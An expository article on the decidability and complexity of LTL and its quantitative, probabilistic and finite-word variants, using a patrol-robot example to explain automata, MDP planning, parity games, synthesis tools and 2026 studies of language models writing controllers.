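# Decidability and complexity costs of quantitative and probabilistic temporal logics

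## Temporal goals, automata and the problems an algorithm has to solve

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. The best known is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", and each formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of events. Infinite sequences suit systems with no natural end point, such as an operating system, a traffic controller or a robot on patrol. Engineers use temporal formulas to verify hardware and software. Researchers in planning and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, use them to state goals. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) is motivated partly by the problem that hand-written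 reward functions are tedious to design and easy to get wrong.

Quantitative and probabilistic temporal logics add numbers such as costs, discount factors, counts and probabilities. Each addition raises the question of whether the resulting problems are decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every instance correctly. If they are, the next question is their complexity, meaning how fast the time and memory needed grow with the input. Both questions are settled for plain LTL, and most of the algorithms used there translate the formula into a finite automaton.

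### A patrol robot in LTL

Take a robot that moves between a dock, a corridor and three rooms, A, B and C. It must visit A and B again and again, for ever, and must never enter C. Let the propositions a, b and c be true when the robot is in the room of that name. At every time step the robot's position yields a label, the set of propositions true there, and its whole future is an infinite word of labels w₀w₁w₂…

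An LTL formula combines propositions with "and", "or", "not" and two basic temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). Truth is relative to a position i in the word:

- a proposition p holds at i if p belongs to wᵢ;
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1;
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i to j − 1.

"Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations: F φ stands for true U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ. A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The patrol goal is then

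G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c.

G F a means that at every moment the robot is either in A or will visit it later, which is equivalent to visiting A infinitely often. Swapping the two operators gives F G a, which requires the robot to eventually stay in A forever. G F a sets no deadline, so a robot that idles for a million steps between visits still satisfies it.

A small automaton can check this goal. It reads the labels one at a time and has four states: *waiting for A*, *waiting for B*, *round complete* and *failed*. It starts in *waiting for A*, moves to *waiting for B* when it reads a, and moves to *round complete* when it then reads b. From there it goes to *waiting for B* if the next label contains a, and otherwise back to *waiting for A*. A label containing c sends it from any state to *failed*, which it never leaves. The automaton accepts if its run passes through *round complete* infinitely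 often, because an infinite word has no last letter and so the run has no final state to check. This is a Büchi automaton, named after J. Richard Büchi, who developed the theory of automata on infinite words in the 1960s along with McNaughton and Rabin, according to Kupferman's *Automata Theory and Model Checking*.

A parity automaton generalises the idea by giving every state a whole-number priority and accepting if the highest priority seen infinitely often is even. Giving *round complete* priority 2 and the other three states priority 1 turns the patrol automaton into a parity automaton for the same goal.

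An omega-regular property is a set of infinite words that some finite automaton of this kind recognises. Every LTL formula defines one, but LTL cannot express some omega-regular properties, such as "a holds at every even position, and anything may happen at the odd ones". Requiring determinism, meaning exactly one next state for each letter, does not reduce expressive power as long as the acceptance condition is rich enough. Deterministic parity automata recognise all omega-regular properties, which is why *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) treats parity objectives as their canonical form. Deterministic Büchi automata miss some of these properties, including F G a, because a Büchi automaton for F G a has to choose nondeterministically the moment from which the robot stays in A.

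### From formula to policy

The automaton describes the goal but not the building. The standard model for the building is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has finitely many states, a choice of actions in each, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. The robot starts at the dock. The ramp takes it to the corridor with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1, while the stairs do so with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. In the corridor, "left" takes it to A with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is, and "right" does the same for B. A shortcut also reaches B with probability 0.95 and C with probability 0.05. Rooms A and B lead back to the corridor, but C has no exit.

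A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its choices may depend on everything that has happened so far. The task is to find a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard method in a form that also works for two logics closely related to LTL.

The next step is to combine the MDP and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. When the robot acts in s, it moves to its next location with the same probabilities as before, while the automaton reads the label of s and moves from q to its successor. The product is also an MDP, and its state records everything about the past that matters for the goal. Here, five locations and four automaton states give 20 pairs, of which the robot can reach 11.

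The algorithm then looks for end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, that the process can stay inside forever, because none of those actions can lead out, and in which every state can reach every other. De Giacomo and colleagues use two facts about end components from Luca de Alfaro's 1997 thesis. First, an agent inside an end component can visit all its states and actions with probability 1 without leaving. Second, under any policy, the run ends up in an end component with probability 1. The long-run behaviour of a policy therefore depends on which component it settles in, and a component is accepting if a run that keeps visiting all of it satisfies the automaton's condition. In the patrol product, the corridor and rooms A and B, paired with the three healthy automaton states, form an accepting end component of seven states. The shortcut is not one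 of its actions, because each use has a 5% chance of leading to C, and a robot that kept using it forever would end up there with probability 1.

The infinite goal is now an ordinary reachability problem, which is to maximize the probability of reaching an accepting end component. Linear programming solves it by finding the smallest non-negative numbers x(s) such that x(s) = 1 on the target states and, everywhere else, x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, α, s′) · x(s′) for every action α. From the dock, the maximum probability is 0.9, achieved by taking the ramp.

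This computation also gives the policy. Outside the accepting components, the robot takes the actions that achieve the optimal x. Inside them, it takes the shortest way to an accepting state. The patrol robot therefore goes left in the corridor when the automaton is waiting for A and right when it is waiting for B. The policy needs no memory on the product. An optimal memoryless policy always exists for parity goals on an MDP, and *Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) relies on this fact in its proofs. In the building, the robot has to keep track of the automaton's state, which serves as its memory.

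After the translation, every step takes time polynomial in the size of the product. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) uses polynomial bounds for finding the maximal end components and for solving the linear program. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) gave the best known bound for finding these components as the smaller of n² and m^1.5, and *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduced the expected time to nearly linear in m. The main source of complexity is the automaton, which can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula.

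In everything that uses this pipeline, a nondeterministic automaton can make the computed probability of success too low, because the policy has to make the automaton's guesses before the random outcomes are known. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot's next room is A or B, and the automaton guesses the room now and accepts if the guess is right. The automaton can accept either outcome, so the true probability of success is 1, but no policy on the product does better than 1/2. Deterministic automata avoid this gap, as do some nondeterministic ones, known as "good for MDPs", which De Giacomo and colleagues use because they can be smaller. One example is the automaton for F G a that jumps at a guessed moment into a part where only a is allowed. The policy can delay the jump until the robot has entered the end component where it will stay.

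### Four questions about the same robot

Four computational problems recur besides finding the best policy for a known MDP, and the five can differ greatly in difficulty even for the same formula.

- Model checking: does this robot, with this controller, satisfy the patrol formula on every possible run?
- Satisfiability: could any robot at all visit A and B for ever and also, from some point on, stay in A?
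- Synthesis: can we construct a controller that keeps up the patrol whatever the people opening and closing the doors do?
- Inclusion: is every route that the new controller allows also a route that the old one allowed?

The formula is unsatisfiable, given that the robot cannot be in two rooms at once. An algorithm can determine this by building the formula's automaton and checking whether it accepts any word. The lecture text *Linear-Time Temporal Logic* traces this connection between formulas and automata back to the 1980s. For model checking, the algorithm builds an automaton for the *negation* of the formula, runs it in step with the system and looks for an accepting run, which would be a counterexample.

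Synthesis resembles planning in an MDP, except that an opponent replaces chance, which may change whether a controller can achieve the goal. In the corridor, "left" fails one time in ten. In the MDP, the robot still reaches A with probability 1 because it can keep trying. An opponent who controls the slips can make "left" fail every time, so no controller can guarantee even one visit to A. With an opponent, the product of the building and a deterministic parity automaton is a parity game between the controller and its environment.

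Verification is a special case of inclusion. *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning* (Bansal, 2020) shows this by assigning each run two values. The first is 1 if the system allows the run and 0 if not, and the second is defined the same way for the specification. The system is correct if the first value never exceeds the second on any run. The same comparison can be made with values other than 0 and 1.

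### Automata with weights

A weighted automaton has a number on each transition, so a run produces a sequence of numbers v₀, v₁, v₂, … and an aggregator turns the sequence into a single value. Three aggregators matter most:

- the sum v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁, for words of finite length n;
- the mean payoff, the limit of (v₀ + … + vₙ₋₁)/n as n grows;
- the discounted sum v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + …, for a discount factor λ between 0 and 1.

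Suppose the trip from A to B goes uphill and uses 4 units of battery, the trip back uses 1, and each trip is one transition. The robot's battery use is then 4, 1, 4, 1, … The sum is 15 after six trips and grows without bound. The mean payoff is 2.5. With λ = 1/2, the discounted sum is (4 + 1/2)/(1 − 1/4) = 6. If the robot starts at B instead, the sequence becomes 1, 4, 1, 4, …, and the discounted sum drops to 4 because it depends mostly on the early trips. The mean payoff is still 2.5, since no finite beginning affects it, however much battery the robot uses there.

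Two details of the definitions cause confusion in the literature. First, the averages in a mean payoff need not converge, so formal definitions take their lower or upper limit. For example, if blocks of zeros and ones alternate and each block is twice as long as the last, the averages keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Second, some authors, including Bansal, discount by dividing by powers of a number d greater than 1, while others multiply by powers of λ, so a discount factor of 2 in one paper corresponds to 1/2 in another.

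A nondeterministic weighted automaton may have many runs on one word. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *QuAK*, a software tool for analysing such automata, define the word's value as the highest value among these runs. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, in *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?*, treat weights as costs and use the lowest value. Automaton 𝒜 is included in automaton ℬ if, for every word w, 𝒜(w) ≤ ℬ(w) under the first convention or 𝒜(w) ≥ ℬ(w) under the second.

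It is easy to decide whether *some* word reaches a given value. For mean payoff, an automaton does best by reaching its best cycle and repeating it forever, and Chalupa and colleagues note that a classical algorithm by Richard Karp finds this cycle in polynomial time. The problem can also be solved in polynomial time for discounted sums. Inclusion, by contrast, compares the best runs of two automata on *every* word, and a good run on one word may bear little relation to a good run on another.

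### The ladder of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources an algorithm needs to solve them in the worst case. The classes that matter for temporal logic are listed below, from easiest to hardest.

| Class | What membership means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | time at most a fixed power of the input length | best policy, once the product exists |
| NP | every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time | a round trip through given cities within a distance budget |
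| PSPACE | polynomial memory, however long the computation takes | LTL satisfiability and model checking |
| EXPTIME | time 2 to the power of a polynomial | satisfiability for CTL, a branching-time relative of LTL |
| 2EXPTIME | time 2 to the power 2 to the power of a polynomial | LTL synthesis |
| Undecidable | no algorithm is correct on every input | whether a program halts |
| Highly undecidable | beyond the arithmetical hierarchy | whether a program that makes free choices can return to its first line infinitely often |

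Each of the first five classes contains the ones above it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Whether P equals NP is still unknown. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, a central NP-complete problem, that are fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many finer lower bounds had depended. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP. P, EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME are provably different, so a problem that is hard for 2EXPTIME has no polynomial algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

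The exact complexity of some problems, such as mean-payoff games, is unknown. In these games, two players move a token along a weighted graph, one trying to raise the long-run average and the other to lower it. Deciding who can reach a given average is in both NP and coNP, which is rare for a problem not known to be in P. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) calls the existence of a polynomial algorithm a major open question and says that all known deterministic algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The second claim already looks out of date, because *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026), from the same month, covers a class of stochastic games to which mean-payoff games reduce. Quasipolynomial time, roughly n to a power of log n, grows far more slowly than exponential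 time.

The bottom two rows also differ in the quantifiers needed to state their problems. Halting is a statement of the form "there is a number n such that the program stops after n steps", so one can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. The arithmetical hierarchy consists of all statements built from such quantifiers over whole numbers, "there is" and "for all", nested to any finite depth. Highly undecidable problems need a quantifier over infinite objects, such as "there is an infinite run", and even a hypothetical device that answered every question about halting would not solve them.

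### Counter machines and what a reduction proves

Most undecidability proofs in this field start from the two-counter machine, a program with two counters, x and y, that each hold a non-negative whole number and start at 0. Almagor and colleagues allow five kinds of command: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter, jump to a given line, jump to one of two lines depending on whether a counter is 0, and halt. For example, a loop that subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y until x is 0 moves the contents of x into y. Two counters can imitate any program, because one number can encode several (2ᵏ3ᵐ stores both k and m) while the other counter serves as scratch space, so no algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it halts.

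A reduction extends this impossibility to another problem. To show that a question Q about weighted automata is undecidable, one gives an algorithm that translates any two-counter machine M into an instance of Q whose answer is "yes" exactly when M halts. If an algorithm for Q existed, it could be run on the translated instance to decide whether M halts, so there is no algorithm for Q. A translation in the other direction, from Q into the halting problem, would not show that Q is undecidable, because decidable questions can also be translated into the halting problem.

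The translation usually treats a word as a claimed record of the machine's run, with one command per letter, and uses the automaton or formula to distinguish correct records from incorrect ones. A finite automaton without weights can check that the commands come in a legal order, but not that a counter really was 0 when the record took the "zero" branch, because that requires comparing numbers of unlimited size. A reduction therefore also shows which feature causes undecidability. The reduction by Almagor and colleagues uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so restricting an automaton to small integers does not restore decidability.

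Undecidability means that no single algorithm stops with the correct answer on every input. The question may still be easy to answer for a particular robot, an algorithm may work for a restricted class of automata, and a procedure may be correct whenever it stops but run forever on some inputs.

### Four enriched demands

The patrol formula leaves out much that an owner would care about. Each of four additions to it introduces a different kind of number.

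A cost bound limits what the patrol may consume. For example, the robot should use at most 3 units of battery per trip in the long run. Bansal's thesis gives a stricter example, in which a robot patrols a grid with recharging stations and must never let its battery fall below zero. Checking one robot against a fixed number is often manageable, but checking whether a new controller uses no more battery than the old one on every sequence of events is a different problem, called an inclusion problem.

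Alur and colleagues use a discounted version of "eventually" that is worth λⁿ if the event first happens at step n, and 0 if it never does. With λ = 0.9, reaching A at step 3 is worth about 0.73 and at step 10 about 0.35. The formula therefore ranks runs by how early they reach A, rather than only dividing them into good and bad.

A counting goal compares how often events happen, as in "at every moment, the robot has visited A at least as often as B". No finite automaton can check this, because A's lead over B can be any whole number and the automaton has only finitely many states to store it.

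A goal can include a probability threshold, as in "whenever the robot is in the corridor, it reaches B without entering C with probability at least 0.95". The pipeline above computes the best probability of satisfying a whole formula, but here the threshold is inside the formula, under an "always". Whether the requirement holds at a given moment depends on all the futures that the policy leaves possible from there, so no single run, however long, is enough to determine it.

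## Building a controller from an LTL formula: the doubly exponential case

LTL problems are computationally hard even without quantities or probabilities in the formula, and how hard depends on the task. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, while synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, as Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1995 that planning in an MDP with an LTL goal is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case is no easier when the environment is random instead of hostile. The difficulty in planning comes from the formula rather than the MDP, so making the formula slightly longer can increase the running time more than making the MDP much larger.

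### Where each exponential comes from

The first exponential appears when an algorithm translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton. Each state is a set of subformulas and represents a guess that exactly these subformulas are true of the rest of the word. As the automaton reads a letter, it checks the present set against the letter and the next set. The present set must contain X φ exactly when the next set contains φ. It must contain φ U ψ exactly when it contains ψ, or contains φ while the next set contains φ U ψ. A run could pass these checks even if ψ never became true, so the automaton accepts only runs in which every guessed "until" is eventually fulfilled. If the formula has k subformulas, the automaton has at most 2ᵏ states.

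This automaton is enough for model checking. An algorithm looking for a counterexample can generate it one state at a time, keeping only the current system state and the current set of subformulas in memory. The search therefore uses polynomial memory, although it may take exponential time.

A controller cannot use this automaton directly, because its guesses depend on future events that an opponent or chance has yet to decide. The algorithm therefore determinises the automaton. For finite words, it tracks the set of all states that the automaton could be in, which turns m states into at most 2ᵐ sets. Since m may already be 2ᵏ, the total is doubly exponential in k. For infinite words, these sets are not enough, because they show that some run can still continue at each moment but not whether any single run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Shmuel Safra's 1988 construction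 recovers this information by arranging the sets in trees, and produces about 2 to the power m log m states. This construction always succeeds, but some weighted automata have no deterministic equivalent, and comparing two of them can be undecidable.

### A short formula with an enormous automaton

An example shows that no better construction can avoid the blow-up. Suppose a door panel sends the robot codes of n bits, one bit per time step, with a gap signal before and after each code. At some point it sends a test signal, once, followed by one last code and then only gaps. The property to recognise is that the last code repeats an earlier one. In LTL it reads

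F ( gap ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹ gap ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ),

where Xⁱ means i copies of X, and Mᵢ is the formula (Xⁱ zero ∧ G (test → Xⁱ zero)) ∨ (Xⁱ one ∧ G (test → Xⁱ one)). The outer F picks out the gap before an earlier code, and Mᵢ requires bit i of that code to equal bit i of the code after the test signal. The length of the formula grows with n². For n = 5 it has about 140 symbols, leaving out brackets.

A nondeterministic automaton can guess which code will come back, store its n bits and compare them with the last code. A simple count gives 5·2ⁿ − 1 states for this. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so when the test signal arrives, its state must determine the set of codes sent so far. Two different sets cannot lead to the same state, because some code belongs to only one of them. If that code followed the test signal, the automaton would accept in both cases or in neither, and would be wrong in one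 of them. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets, so the automaton needs at least that many states.

| n | Possible codes | States that suffice with guessing | States needed without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 19 | at least 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 39 | at least 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 79 | at least 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 159 | at least 4,294,967,296 |

The controller can be just as large. If the robot has to light a lamp right after the last code if and only if that code is a repeat, the controller also needs a state for every set of codes. For n = 5, listing the controller state by state takes more than four billion entries. A circuit can store the same information in 32 one-bit memory cells, one per code. The format a tool uses for its controllers therefore matters a good deal in practice.

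Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-hard, so even an algorithm that avoids building a huge automaton needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. The hardness proofs reduce from alternating Turing machines with exponentially long tapes, which solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. Controller and environment take turns choosing the machine's moves, and a short formula checks that every tape cell carries over correctly from one step to the next, comparing addresses bit by bit much as above. In an MDP, chance makes the environment's choices. Each choice has positive probability, so a policy that succeeds with probability 1 has to cope with all of them. "Good for MDPs" automata are often smaller, but no algorithm can always build one in singly exponential time, because that would put LTL planning in EXPTIME and contradict its 2EXPTIME-completeness.

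### Solving the game

The last step of synthesis is to solve the parity game, in which controller and environment move a token around a graph and the highest recurring priority decides who wins. The winner always has a memoryless strategy, so the controller needs no memory beyond the state of the automaton. The first algorithms took exponential time. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, by Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan (2017), presents a quasipolynomial algorithm that takes about N^(log d + 6) time for N positions and d priorities. The gain is only theoretical so far, because quasipolynomial algorithms have been the slowest in practical comparisons.

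In *Attractors Is All You Need*, van der Heijden (November 2025) announced a polynomial algorithm for parity games, but it fails on a game with five positions. In the paper's convention, the player Even wins if the *lowest* recurring priority is even. Position v has priority 1 and belongs to Even, who can move from it to w (priority 2) or u (priority 0). From w the token returns to v. From u it goes to a pair of positions with priority 3 that lead only to each other. Even loses from every position, because moving between v and w forever gives a lowest recurring priority of 1 and leaving through u gives 3. The published algorithm nevertheless declares that Even wins from v and w. It marks v as harmless because Even can reach the 0 at u from there, and it keeps that mark after discarding u as lost. The kind of bound proved in 2017 is therefore still the best known, and Soleymani and Farina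 (2026) cite it as such in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, almost a year after van der Heijden's paper.

Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, which reduce to simple stochastic games, where chance decides the move at some positions and one player tries to reach a target. In July 2026, the fastest randomised algorithm for these two harder families was still the subexponential one in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (Zwick, 2026). In October, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, their stochastic version and mean-payoff parity games, which combine a long-run average with a parity condition. These algorithms appear as one family of results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model.

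Soleymani and Farina independently found an algorithm for simple stochastic games, using a more general method. The values of such a game are a fixed point, meaning that they stay the same when each position's value is replaced by the best value among its successors, or by the average at a chance position. With a slight discount, this replacement shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate solutions by a factor of 1 − γ. Repeating it therefore converges, but takes exponentially many rounds when γ is exponentially small. The new algorithm instead keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and, in every round, moves one face inward along each axis, so that each side shrinks to 7/8 of its length. To decide which faces are safe to move, it splits the coordinates into two halves, solves the two smaller problems recursively, and combines many weakly reliable answers by majority vote,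 using a technique based on boosting in machine learning. With d coordinates and precision ε, the total work is log(1/γε) raised to a constant multiple of log² d. The method works for any map that shrinks distances in this way, whereas OpenAI's algorithms rely on the structure of games, in particular that raising the value of one position never lowers that of another.

A controller needs a strategy, and knowing the values of a mean-payoff game is little help in finding one. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) proved that an algorithm for turning known values into optimal strategies could be used, with polynomially many calls, to solve any mean-payoff game from scratch. The same holds even if one player's optimal strategy is also given. In a discounted MDP, by contrast, the best policy can be computed from the values in linear time.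 In a note added before publication, Dorfman and Zwick pointed out that their reductions still matter after OpenAI's result, because its quasipolynomial bound is not yet polynomial.

None of these algorithms removes either of the two exponentials in synthesis, because both come from constructing the game, before any algorithm starts to solve it. For n = 5, take for example a game with N = 2³² positions and d = 32 priorities. An algorithm that takes N to the power d steps needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The 2017 bound cuts this to 2³⁵², and a quadratic algorithm would need 2⁶⁴. When N is 2 to the power 2ⁿ and d is 2ⁿ, even the first algorithm takes 2 to the power 4ⁿ steps, which is still doubly exponential. Synthesis was therefore known to be in 2EXPTIME long before 2017, and a polynomial algorithm for parity games would leave it there. Faster game solving helps most when the graph is given directly, as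 with a robot that must keep its average battery use low in a known building against an opponent.

Two further results from October 2026 help to explain why such games are easier in practice than in theory. Both use smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the worst possible graph and weights and random noise then disturbs the weights. Policy iteration starts from arbitrary strategies and keeps improving them. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, showed that, with high probability, it solves deterministic mean-payoff and discounted games on any graph in time polynomial in the number of positions and in 1/ρ, where ρ is the standard deviation of the noise. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* proves the stronger statement that the *expected* running time is polynomial,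 so rare slow cases cannot dominate the average. The same argument cannot extend to games with chance, because policy iteration has a super-polynomial smoothed lower bound even on MDPs.

These guarantees suit measured costs, such as battery use, better than games built from formulas. The usual translation of a parity game into a mean-payoff game gives priority p a weight of (−N)ᵖ, so that one visit to a higher priority outweighs any number of visits to lower ones on a cycle. Scaling the weights to the interval from −1 to 1 makes those of low priorities tiny. The noise must be small enough to preserve them, so 1/ρ grows exponentially with the number of priorities.

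### Cheaper logics and what they give up

The 2EXPTIME bound holds for LTL as a whole, so a faster method has to restrict the formulas or change the logic. In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar restricted the formulas to GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies its assumptions, the controller satisfies its guarantees". Each side may contain initial conditions, rules that link one step to the next, and goals of the form G F p. The patrol can be written as "if every door opens infinitely often, the robot visits A and B infinitely often and never enters C". An algorithm can solve this game directly on the joint settings of the propositions, without determinising an automaton. Its running time is polynomial in the number of settings, and so singly exponential in the number of propositions.

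GR(1) cannot express every combination of long-run goals. For example, "from some point on, stay in the north wing, and return to the dock infinitely often" (F G north ∧ G F dock) has no GR(1) equivalent, even with extra propositions as memory. Engineers also have to encode by hand anything that spans more than one step. Finally, a GR(1) specification requires its guarantees only if its assumptions hold, so a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption fail. If a robot can violate an assumption by holding a door shut, it may do so and never patrol, unless the engineer rules this out.

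LTLf keeps the operators of LTL but interprets them over finite words, which suits tasks that end, such as delivering a parcel. The subset construction is then enough to determinise the automaton, and standard algorithms can minimise the result. Solving the game only requires checking whether the controller can reach an accepting state, which takes time linear in the size of the graph. This helps practical tools a great deal. The worst case does not change, because the example with the door codes also works over finite words, and LTLf synthesis is still 2EXPTIME-complete.

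Pure-past LTL (PPLTL) removes an exponential. It replaces "next" and "until" with "yesterday" and "since", and evaluates a formula at the last position of a finite word. "φ since ψ" holds now if ψ holds, or if φ holds now and "φ since ψ" held one step ago. An automaton can therefore update one bit per subformula as it reads, without guessing, so a formula with k subformulas yields a deterministic automaton with about 2ᵏ states. Synthesis from PPLTL formulas is EXPTIME-complete.

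PPLTL and LTLf can express the same properties, but some need much longer formulas in PPLTL. One example is the finite version of the door-code property, whose deterministic automaton needs at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. A PPLTL formula with k subformulas yields an automaton with only about 2ᵏ states, so k must be at least 2ⁿ. For 20-bit codes, that is over a million subformulas, while the length of the LTLf formula grows with n². For this property, PPLTL avoids an exponential step in the algorithm only by making the formula exponentially longer. Other properties have exponentially shorter formulas in PPLTL, so the choice depends on which logic is more natural for a given requirement.

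LTLf+ and PPLTL+, which De Giacomo and colleagues used for MDPs, extend these finite-word logics to infinite words. In both, a finite-word formula can be required to hold for all prefixes of the infinite word, for some prefix, for infinitely many, or for all but finitely many, and these requirements can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The PPLTL+ formula for the patrol requires that infinitely many prefixes end in A, infinitely many end in B, and none ends in C. Both logics have the same expressive power as LTL and need only automata on finite words, which avoids Safra's trees.

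| Logic | Synthesis | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | determinisation on infinite words |
| GR(1) | singly exponential in the number of propositions | fixed format, no general mix of long-run goals |
| LTLf | 2EXPTIME-complete | finite tasks only |
| PPLTL | EXPTIME-complete | finite tasks only, and some formulas become exponentially longer |
| LTLf+ | 2EXPTIME-complete | model checking rises from PSPACE to EXPSPACE |
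| PPLTL+ | EXPTIME-complete | some formulas become exponentially longer |

PPLTL+ can express every property that LTL can, and its synthesis problem has exponentially lower complexity. These facts are consistent because complexity is measured in the length of the formula, and translating an LTL formula into PPLTL+ can make it long enough to cancel the reduction.

### Dedicated tools and the synthesis competition

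The formulas that engineers write are often much easier than the worst case. SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, had 1,586 specifications in its 2025 LTL track and allowed 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each. According to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and the runner-up, SemML, 1,295, both about 82%. The organisers' data list 458 specifications as realisable, meaning that some controller exists, 419 as unrealisable, and 709 with no recorded status.

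Whether a formula is realisable can depend on who controls which variable. The formula G (r ↔ X g) demands a grant g exactly one step after every request r. If the environment controls r and the controller sets g, the controller can satisfy the formula with one bit of memory. If the roles are reversed, the controller would have to predict the environment's next move at every step, so the formula is unrealisable.

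SemML follows the standard route from formula to parity automaton to game, but avoids building the whole automaton. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) explain in *SemML 2.0* that each automaton state is labelled with LTL formulas that describe what remains to be satisfied. The tool can compute a state's successors from this label alone, when it needs them. It alternates between adding states and testing whether the part built so far already decides the game, and a machine-learning model uses the labels to predict which moves are likely to win. A bad prediction slows the tool down but cannot produce a wrong controller. The new version also shrinks its controllers and can output the environment's winning strategy when a formula is unrealisable. On the 2025 benchmarks, Křetínský and colleagues report that it solves significantly more instances than ltlsynt, the older tool Strix and their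 own previous version, and is much faster.

### Language models that propose controllers

Two studies from 2026 search for a controller without using an automaton. A large language model reads the specification and writes a controller, which a model checker then tests. The language model's controller may be wrong, but the check is reliable and is only a PSPACE problem. The studies reached opposite conclusions about how well this method works.

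Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, used 433 benchmarks, all marked as realisable, and allowed ten minutes for each. GPT-5 had one attempt per benchmark, a medium reasoning setting and a cap of 16,384 output tokens. A smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, could retry until time ran out, but received no information about its mistakes. *Natural Synthesis* used all 1,586 benchmarks, newer models at their highest reasoning settings, and up to two rounds of repair. After a failed check, the model received the counterexample, an execution of its circuit that violates the specification.

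| System | Benchmarks | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 433 realisable | 10 minutes | 396 (91%) |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 433 realisable | 10 minutes, including the check | 229 (53%) |
| Qwen, repeated attempts | 433 realisable | 10 minutes, including checks | 50 (12%) |
| ltlsynt | 1,586 | 60 minutes | 1,297 (82%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 1,586 | 10 minutes for the check | 1,193 (75%) |
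| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two repairs | 1,586 | 10 minutes per check | 1,355 (85%) |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,586 | 10 minutes for the check | 1,392 (88%) |
| GPT-5.5, two repairs | 1,586 | 10 minutes per check | 1,467 (92%) |

Feedback explains part of the difference, adding 162 solutions for Gemini and 75 for GPT-5.5. Reasoning explains more, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 benchmarks with reasoning switched off. The output format also matters. Egolf and colleagues got 229 correct answers from GPT-5 when it wrote in the model checker's input language, but only 150 when it wrote in AIGER, a format that lists individual logic gates. Syntax errors alone caused 145 of the AIGER attempts to fail.

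*Natural Synthesis* has its models write Verilog, a hardware language that can declare a large memory in one line. One benchmark asks for a signal once all 27 clients have reported in since the last signal. The circuit stores a 27-bit register and takes fewer than 20 lines, while a state-by-state controller with the same register would have about 134 million states. A high-level format like this lets a model write controllers that would be impractical to list state by state, but it doesn't eliminate the checker's work. For 30-bit door codes, Verilog could declare the necessary memory in one line, but the checker would have to handle about a billion one-bit cells.

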